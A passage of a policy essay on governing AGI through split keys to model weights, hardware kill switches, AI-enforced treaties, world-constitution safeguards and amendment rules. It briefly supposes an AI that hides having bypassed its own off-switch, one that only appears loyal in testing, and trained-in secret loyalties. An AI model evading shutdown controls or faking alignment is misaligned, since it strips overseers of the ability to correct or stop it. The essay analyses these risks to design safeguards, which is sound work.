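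Cryptographers have known how to split a secret this way since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method based on simple geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Similarly, it takes six points to determine a polynomial curve of degree five. The project could encrypt the weights with a secret number and choose such a curve that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each of the nine founders would receive a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six could combine their points to work out the number, but five would learn nothing about it.

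The engineering is harder than the mathematics. Chips have to decrypt the weights to run a large model at a useful speed, so soldiers who occupied a data centre could try to copy the decrypted weights. Secure chips would make copying more difficult, though Baker and colleagues expect today's versions to be hackable. The founders' consent would also mean little if they gave it once and the model then ran indefinitely, so the project would do better to require six approvals every day or week.

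Splitting the weights protects one model but not the knowledge of how to build it. Britain and the United States shared control of 60 Thor missiles in England from 1959 to 1963, and launching one required keys from both a British and an American officer. This gave Britain a veto over those missiles, but the United States had plenty of others. Similarly, a country with half the project's computing power and most of its engineers might train another model.

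MacAskill doesn't specify how many leaders must agree to use a kill switch. If one were enough, each founder could stop the project by accident or as blackmail. Suppose each has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of shutting it down without good reason. The chance that at least one of the nine does so is then about 17 per cent each year. If a shutdown required three founders, the chance that three or more would want a needless one in the same year would be less than 0.1 per cent. Any three of the other eight could still stop an American takeover.

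An off-switch that works by sending a signal is useless if soldiers cut the cable. Chips that stop working unless they regularly receive signed permission from the founders would be safer. But hardware off-switches still need research, and a founder that learned to bypass its own off-switch would have a strong incentive to hide that.

### Agreements that AI enforces

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have described a much more powerful tool, an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, sets out the steps. The founders first train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to uphold it. Then they either let it govern, or they design every military and police AI to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text is unclear. These AIs also watch for anyone trying to build armed AI with other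 loyalties. The founders store copies of the original AGI in several places and reload it from time to time to check that its successors haven't drifted from the original goals.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, without a world government. This could solve the commitment problem that arises when Blue promises to share the gains from a decisive strategic advantage. If Blue's own armed machines refused to break the treaty, Green would have reason to believe the promise.

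Both countries would need several things that they don't yet have:

- **Reliable alignment:** the AI has to pursue what the treaty means, including in situations its drafters never imagined. An AI that only appeared loyal during testing would be worse than none.
- **Readable weights:** each side has to confirm that the other's AI has no hidden instructions. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle after large advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.
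- **Complete coverage:** the agreement has to include every military and police AI in both countries. A small robot army that inspectors missed could overturn it.

The last two also raise the same secrecy problem that kept inspectors out of the Soviet Union. An inspector who can read the weights of an American military AI can learn how it fights and perhaps how to defeat it. Timing is also a problem, because the countries need an AI advanced enough to enforce the treaty but have to install it before either of them is strong enough to refuse.

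MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution. The comparison shows a further difficulty, because the two men disagreed about it within two years of its taking effect. In 1791 Hamilton thought it let Congress charter a national bank, and Madison thought it didn't. An AGI could give a consistent answer to such a question, but it would be choosing between two reasonable readings and then enforcing its choice with an army. (Such an arrangement could also last almost indefinitely, which raises the question of how anyone could change it.)

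### The case that a world body would become a tyranny

Kant thought the laws of a world monarchy would lose their effect as its territory grew, and that after crushing "the germs of goodness" it would collapse into anarchy. Waltz thought the mere prospect of a world government would lead states to prepare for a world civil war, since none could risk letting its enemies control the centre. The philosopher Michael Walzer fears that a strong world government, even a peaceful and kind one, would wear away the distinct cultures that make human life varied.

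The economist Bryan Caplan developed the modern version of the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter published in 2008. Foreign armies destroyed some totalitarian regimes, including Nazi Germany, as 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* recounts. Others softened when a leader died. In a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. Technology could also stop it from softening, by keeping rulers alive much longer or helping them choose successors who would never reform anything.

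Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. In the chapter he also put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He calls these figures guesses, but the gap between the last two is central to his argument. He fears that people will create a world government because of exaggerated warnings of doom, when "unification itself is the greater threat". On Econlib (2008) he added that many problems people once thought intolerable were better than the alternative.

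Ilya Somin, a law professor who favours free trade and open borders, argues in an essay for the Cato Institute that people choose governments better by moving than by voting. He supports migration for this reason, and opposes world government because nobody could emigrate from it. One vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to learn about policy, whereas a family deciding where to live has a strong reason to learn and can act on what it finds. He adds that voters would understand a world government's policies even less than their own country's, and would have no successful neighbours to learn from, whereas Eastern Europeans before 1989 could learn from the West.

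Somin doesn't expect a federal structure to prevent this. He points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, especially in crises. He supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and calculates a 37 per cent chance that it will have done so within a century. But 37 per cent is the chance that it would still be a democracy, so the chance of dictatorship is 63 per cent.

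Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir, gave the argument a religious form in 2025. In lectures and in an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he argued that the Antichrist would come to power by talking endlessly about catastrophe. Thiel said that people who fear nuclear war, climate change or AI usually propose some kind of world government, and that they would welcome a ruler who promised peace and safety by stopping technology. Douthat replied that such a ruler might be glad to have the surveillance tools Palantir had already built.

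A government that promises to prevent a disaster can always claim that the disaster is still coming. For example, after a fire in the German parliament in February 1933, Hitler's government warned of a communist uprising and suspended civil liberties by emergency decree. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

These are serious objections, and the lack of outside rivals is the most serious, because no constitutional clause can replace such rivals. But Caplan and Somin compare a world government with a world of many independent states, and a technology race might end that world too. If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, its rulers would have no rivals and would not be bound by a constitution that the rest of humanity had agreed to. Caplan also wrote that nuclear war was the only catastrophe in the book that made him hesitate. Someone who puts the risk from an AI race at 40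 per cent, as in the Blue and Green example, could accept all his estimates about tyranny and still want a world body.

The objections also apply less to a body with narrow powers. If it regulated only dangerous technologies, nearly 200 countries would still compete on taxes, schools and civil liberties, and people could still move between them. Somin warns, though, that strong global institutions can become a world state without being called one, and that voters would then be slower to resist.

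### Constitutional safeguards

*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, describes a constitution as a way to deter abuses of power, and traces the idea of dividing power to the Greek historian Polybius. In a body that regulates AI, dividing power means separating the inspectors who look for violations from the judges who rule on them, and both from the commanders of any soldiers. An agency that did all three could accuse, convict and occupy a rival's laboratory within a day.

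Some reformers would weaken one such check to make enforcement more certain. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council "may" use force when milder measures fail. In the version that Lopez-Claros and colleagues adapt from Clark and Sohn, the General Assembly "shall" do so. The Assembly would then lose the freedom to hold back when the violator had nuclear weapons.

Individuals also need a court that can overrule the world body. In October 2001 the UN added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to a list of people it suspected of financing terrorism, and governments froze his assets. Kadi had no hearing and could not see the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's order against him because it violated his rights. In 2009 the UN created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and in 2012 it took Kadi off the list. A world body that could freeze an engineer's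 bank account or confiscate a company's chips would make similar mistakes. A European court helped Kadi, so a world constitution should leave regional courts free to protect people while a world court decides their cases.

Rights matter most in an emergency, when officials most want to ignore them. The constitution could list some that nobody may suspend, such as the right to a hearing and the right to criticise the world body. To prevent open-ended suspensions of other rights, like the one under Germany's Reichstag Fire Decree of 1933, it could also make every emergency power expire within weeks unless a supermajority of the assembly renewed it.

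Subsidiarity is the principle that a central body should act only where smaller ones can't do the job. The European Union lets national parliaments object when they think a proposed law breaks this rule, and if a third of them do, the European Commission has to reconsider. By 2016 this had happened three times, and the Commission withdrew only one of the proposals. A world constitution would need something stronger, such as a court that could strike down laws that break the rule.

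A right to leave would be the best protection against tyranny, but a country that could withdraw at will could start racing the next day. Drafters could partly resolve this conflict by keeping a state that left bound by the limits on dangerous technology for a fixed period, while letting any person move freely between member countries. Somin concedes that a world government might increase people's choices by removing barriers to migration, though he doubts that it would.

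The political scientist Daniel Deudney offers the most useful theory of how to combine these safeguards. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection both from anarchy, where nobody restrains their enemies, and from hierarchy, where nobody restrains their rulers. Republics address both dangers by having each part restrain the others. His main example is the United States before the Civil War, which he regards as a union of states, neither an alliance nor an ordinary nation-state. Madison calculated in 1788 that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and the states could oppose it with a militia of nearly half a million.

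Clark and Sohn's plan would reverse Madison's ratio of state militia to federal troops, because the world force would be the only army left. Deudney would rather have states lock away their most dangerous weapons under mutual inspection than hand them to a central authority. Applied to AI, his theory supports splitting model weights, scattering data centres and keeping several armed powers that can check one another, rather than relying on a single superintelligence to guard everyone. Enforcement would be weaker, because states that keep their weapons can use them to resist. The American states kept their militias and used them in 1861, at the start of a civil war in which more than 600,000 soldiers died.

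Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the AI's own rules should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person, a safeguard that earlier constitutions didn't need. Engineers could still train a secret loyalty into it, so teams from several founders would have to watch the training and test the result. Even a loyal and honest system would be hard to supervise. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are similarly intelligent. A judge who can usually tell when a minister's reasons make no sense might find a superintelligence's reasons persuasive whether or not they were true.

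### Soldiers who can refuse

Many safeguards against tyranny work only because people disobey orders. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In December 2024, the South Korean president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers avoided using force, and legislators got inside and voted to end martial law less than three hours after it began.

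A ruler whose soldiers and officials are machines wouldn't have this problem. Some safeguards would then weaken much more than others.

| Safeguard | Whose refusal it depends on | If AI does their work |
|---|---|---|
| World force of mixed nationality | Soldiers who won't attack their own country | Fails, because robots have no home country |
| Court rulings against the executive | Police who obey the judges | Fails if the executive controls the police AI |
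| Strikes and tax refusal | Workers whom the government needs | Weakens as the government needs fewer of them |
| Whistleblowing | Staff who know about an abuse | Weakens, because fewer people know |
| Split weights and kill switches | Officials in several capitals | Survives if people still hold the keys |
| Rival armed states | Foreign governments | Survives if their AI is about as strong |

Deudney's theory favours the safeguards that survive, because they depend on separate governments rather than on the consciences of one government's employees. But they protect countries from one another better than they protect citizens from their own rulers. For example, all nine founders could follow the rules for sharing keys while each used obedient machines against its own citizens.

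Designers could try to make AI agents refuse to break the law even when their owners order them to, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025. A police AI like this might be more dependable than a frightened conscript, but only if the ruler couldn't retrain it or rewrite the law. A single change to the weights could also corrupt a million robots overnight, whereas a ruler would have to persuade each human soldier. A constitution could reduce that danger by requiring the armed forces to use AI from several independent developers and by reserving some jobs for people, such as guarding the data centres.

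### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and also quoted public remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deployed them first. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

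Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but a spokesperson for the company responded that Amodei has often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that people should not give up self-determination or legitimate government to become safer or more efficient. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and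 free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

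These executives all compete with one another, and they lose nothing by opposing a surrender to machines. They agree on the principle more than the headlines suggest, since none of them has publicly argued that AI should govern. The important disagreement is over where a task ends and government begins. Driving a car is clearly a task. An autonomous weapon that chooses whom to kill also performs a task, but it replaces a soldier who could have refused to kill.

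An AI that enforced a treaty would be well over Amodei's line if nobody could overrule it. But if the American president could overrule it alone, China would have no reason to trust it. The two governments could avoid both problems by agreeing that they could switch the system off only together. That would bind both governments while still letting people overrule the AI. Their citizens and every other country would have to trust the two governments not to use that power against them.

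## Deciding how the constitution can be changed or ended

Even a careful convention will make mistakes, and a world government would be unusually slow to notice them because it would have no rivals to expose its weaknesses and no foreign countries to study. Japan, by contrast, learned from the arrival of Western warships in the 1850s that its old institutions could not defend it. In 1871 its new government sent many of its leaders abroad to study foreign ones, and the constitution of 1889 borrowed heavily from Prussia's. Without such outside lessons, the founders of a world government would have to write ways to correct mistakes into the constitution itself.

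### How a short hold on power could become permanent

The danger is lock-in, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define as a moment when uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run falls sharply. MacAskill prefers this definition in his Forethought essay on path-dependence because a locked-in society can still change. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, its government might change enormously afterwards, but the outcome of that contest would still have shaped what followed. A constitution that allows amendments can therefore still cause lock-in if the same small group always decides which amendments pass.

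Rulers could reach that point without a long-term plan. Suppose the leaders of a world government can entrench themselves for ten years. They could use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how much safer each stage makes the next. If the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power at every stage, they have a 35 per cent chance of keeping it through ten stages. Ten stages that began at ten years and kept doubling would last more than 10,000 years. If the chance of losing power halves at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, they have about an 81 per cent chance of keeping power indefinitely. More than half of their total risk of losing power comes in the first stage, and nearly nine tenths in the first three. A rule for removing them is therefore most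 useful in the first few years, when people are also most likely to trust them.

### How long constitutions last

History suggests that it is hard to make a constitution permanent. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) found that national constitutions since 1789 have lasted 17 years on average. Half end by age 18, and only 19 per cent reach 50. The average is 32 years in Western Europe and about 10 in Africa. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same three political scientists, gives a median lifespan of 19 years. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) report that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions have lasted 100 years.

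The risk also falls much more slowly than in the halving example. Elkins (2009), in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, reports that it peaks at about 27 deaths a year per 1,000 constitutions at age 15, and is still about 20 per 1,000 at age 50. (The peak looks too low, since a risk that never exceeded it would leave about 60 per cent of constitutions alive at 19, not half. The slow decline matters more here.)

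These figures are less reassuring than they seem, because a constitution often ends when a ruler wants to stay in power. In such cases, its short life is evidence of entrenchment. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and wrote another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela also replaced their countries' constitutions with ones that let presidents stay in office longer.

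A world constitution would also avoid some of the usual reasons constitutions are replaced. In the 2007 study, defeat in war raised the risk of replacement by about half, and each recent new constitution in a neighbouring country raised it by about 12 per cent. Neither could happen under a world government, but coups, which roughly doubled the risk, still could.

Advanced AI might remove other causes of a government's fall. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers who could design the next generation's preferences wouldn't need to watch people, because nobody would want to rebel. Better forecasting would prevent many of the blunders that bring governments down, and an AI could enforce the constitution indefinitely. None of this technology exists yet, and some of it may never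 work. But leaders who hoped to have it later would only need to keep power by ordinary methods until it arrived.

The present order could be a kind of lock-in too, because the security dilemma keeps the major powers arming and none wants to give up its independence first. This is a reason to create a world body, but not to make it hard to change.

### Tools for change and their records

Drafters have several ways to keep a constitution or treaty open to correction, and most have been used before in some form.

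| Tool | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment by supermajority | Norway, 1814: two thirds of parliament, after an election | 316 amendments in 200 years |
| Unamendable clauses | Tunisia, 2014 | The president replaced the whole constitution in 2022 |
| Scheduled review | UN Charter, 1955 | Members agreed to hold a conference but never held it |
| Fixed term, then a decision on extension | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995 | Members extended it indefinitely |
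| Withdrawal after notice | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2003 | North Korea left and later tested a bomb |
| Interim agreement | Intelsat, 1964 | A less American-dominated agreement replaced it in 1973 |

Amendment has the best record of helping constitutions last. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution much easier to amend than average has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is much harder to amend. Politically stable countries may choose easier amendment rules, so the rules probably don't explain the whole gap. Still, people who can't amend a constitution have a reason to discard it. Elkins and colleagues also warn that a rigid constitution may do badly when technology changes quickly.

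The US Constitution is the famous exception. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who was still smoking at 118 and lived to 122. The Constitution's long life is a poor reason to copy its amendment rule.

Norway requires constitutional amendments to be proposed in one parliament and passed by a two-thirds vote in the next, after an election. The delay gives voters a say and stops a temporary majority from rushing changes through. Norwegians used this method to turn a monarchy with a state church into a parliamentary democracy with universal suffrage, and to remove the constitution's bans on Jews in 1851 and on Jesuits in 1956. Yet the constitution has always forbidden amendments that contradict its "spirit". If courts had interpreted that clause strictly as it was understood in 1814, when the constitution was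 written, it might have protected the bans.

Unamendable clauses protect whatever their drafters cared about most. Germany's protect human dignity and democracy, while those in Fiji's 2013 constitution protect the immunity of people involved in coups. Such clauses don't always keep a constitution in force. Tunisia's was replaced even though it contained them.

The UN Charter's drafters tried to make the Charter easy to review. If governments had not held a review conference within ten years, the question would go automatically on the General Assembly's agenda. In 1955, a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could call a conference, instead of the usual two thirds of the Assembly, according to the US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*. The paper predicted outright opposition only from the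 Soviet bloc, but reservations from many others, including Commonwealth, West European and Scandinavian members. That November the Assembly adopted the *Proposal to call a General Conference of the Members* (1956), which accepted the conference in principle but put off choosing a date. Members never chose one. Even if they had, the special rule applied only to calling the conference, and all five permanent members of the Security Council would still have had to ratify any change.

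The Non-Proliferation Treaty required a majority of its members to decide, after 25 years, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers promised in return to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban and to take part in stronger reviews. The vote on extension had been the other members' best source of leverage, and they could not use it again. The reviews of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. A series of fixed terms would have preserved the other members' influence, but the ban on new nuclear powers would have been in doubt at the end of each term.

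A right to withdraw lets an unhappy member leave without changing the rules for everyone else, but in a technology race it also lets a cheating member leave legally. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its decision one day before the three months' notice ran out. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. An AI treaty should at least require a member that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

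### Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat is the best example of a dominant country accepting temporary control and later giving much of it up. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned a global satellite system. The government wanted to reach developing countries too, but feared that AT&T would serve mainly rich ones. It also wanted a quick victory in the space race with the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build an international system with other governments.

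The United States kept the negotiations small. It avoided the UN because it expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind, so they bargained together for the best terms they could get. Governments opened the interim agreement for signature in August 1964, only two years after Congress acted.

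The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave the United States 61 per cent of the votes, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. Every founder's share would shrink as new members joined, but newcomers could hold at most 17 per cent between them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent. On 14 important matters, the United States also needed support from others.

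In return, the United States promised to renegotiate. The governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members aimed to have a new agreement in force by January 1970. But the interim agreement would remain in effect until it was replaced, so any delay would prolong American control.

The first conference, in February 1969, failed to settle the text, and so did a second the next year. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, which a working group turned into a draft, and a third conference agreed on the final version in May 1971. The new agreement took effect in February 1973, after a delay of about three years.

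| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US votes | 61% at first, never below about 50.6% | At most 40% on the board, however much it used the system |
| Ordinary decisions | A majority of votes cast, which the US had by itself | Two thirds of votes from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors |
| Could the US block a decision alone? | Yes | No, it needed at least three other governors |
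| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

The second way of reaching a decision made the biggest difference. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still stop others from reaching two thirds. But if every governor except the American and two others supported a proposal, it passed regardless of how many votes they held. Under the definitive INTELSAT agreement, amendments similarly needed ratification either by two thirds of members holding two thirds of the investment, or by 85 per cent of members regardless of investment. An amendment then bound every member that stayed in the organization.

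The United States could have refused all this, because the definitive agreement needed approval from members with two thirds of the old votes and the United States had more than half. It gave way partly because it had already got what it wanted. According to Forethought's history, American officials cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite, and expected their technological lead to shrink. They also still needed other countries' ground stations and goodwill.

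Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. Competition ended an institution that had outlived much of its purpose, but a world AGI monopoly would have no competitors to end it this way.

### When the draft AGI treaty runs out

MacAskill borrowed the interim idea for the draft treaty in Forethought's plan for an international AGI project. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI arrived in 2043, for example, they would have only two years.

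Under the draft, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived. AI might take over research, or most military planning, years before it met MacAskill's demanding definition of AGI. A member that benefited from the interim terms would have a strong incentive to argue for a strict reading of that definition.

Five years could also be a long time. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, members would experience 50 years' worth of change before the deadline. The 2045 date prevents an endless dispute about the definition, but it doesn't help if AGI arrives early.

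The draft has no rule for what happens if members miss the deadline. They could copy Intelsat and let the old terms continue, but then the United States would keep its 52 per cent of the equity for as long as it rejected every new agreement. If the treaty lapsed, members could start racing again, with half of the project's computing power already in the United States. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement in force. Countries can informally keep to an agreement after it expires, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when their 1972 interim limits on missiles ran out in 1977. But neither was far enough ahead to gain much by abandoning those limits.

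If members can't agree on a successor to the interim terms by the deadline, a better default would be an outcome that the strongest member dislikes. Suppose that member values the interim terms at 80, a fair successor at 60 and a halt to the project at 40. It will refuse the successor if the interim terms continue automatically, but accept it if the project would otherwise have to halt. The treaty could also cap any member's votes at 40 per cent after the deadline, as Intelsat eventually did.

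Members would have to protect the expiry date itself. If the United States gained two thirds of the votes, as the draft's voting rules could allow, it could postpone that date whenever it liked. Changing the date should therefore require the consent of nearly every founder.

None of these clauses would restrain a member that no longer needed the others. In 1973 the United States could not run a global network without other countries' cooperation, but a country whose AI could supply its economy and army might not need anyone. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead is growing. The deadline would have more force if the founders' divided keys to the model stopped working when the interim treaty expired, though the country with the most engineers might still build another model. Members would do better to settle the main terms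 of the successor before AGI, while each still has something the others need.

MacAskill suggests much shorter terms in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. If a month-long convention proved too short, delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. They could keep extending the process until they had thought enough. One reader objected that this looks like a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. The objection is fair if those in charge can extend their own terms, but requiring the consent of people outside the government for any extension would weaken it.

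Short terms also create more chances for talks to fail. If each renewal has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 40 per cent over ten yearly renewals, compared with about 10 per cent over two five-year renewals.

### Rules that allow correction and still reassure rivals

Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. He had calculated that by then, most of the adults alive when it began would be dead, and he didn't think the dead should govern the living. His method would give no expiry date for people who had stopped ageing. Elkins and colleagues tend to favour longer-lasting constitutions. They argue that citizens need time to learn what a constitution requires before they can defend it, and that frequent rewriting lets ambitious politicians design rules for their own short-term benefit.

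Rivals also have reason to want a constitution that is hard to change. China would gain little from an agreed limit on AI training if an American-led majority could repeal it as soon as America was ready to race. Giving both countries a veto over every change would solve that problem, but it would also let either country block a lower compute threshold after better algorithms made the old one useless.

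The constitution could make limits easier to tighten than to loosen. An ordinary supermajority could tighten a limit, provided the tighter limit also bound the countries that voted for it. Loosening a limit would need the consent of both rivals. This would make mistaken restrictions hard to remove, so each tightening should lapse after a few years unless members confirmed it.

Drafters also have to decide whether each power continues or expires when members can't agree. If changing that default takes a two-thirds vote, just over a third of the votes can preserve it. The basic limits on dangerous technology should continue by default, because a lapse could restart the race. Powers to detain people, censor them or command troops should expire by default, so that a minority who fear abuse can end them. Inspection is harder to classify, because inspectors protect the limits but can also harass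 opponents. Inspections of data centres and chip factories could continue by default, while any power to search homes or private messages would expire unless members renewed it.
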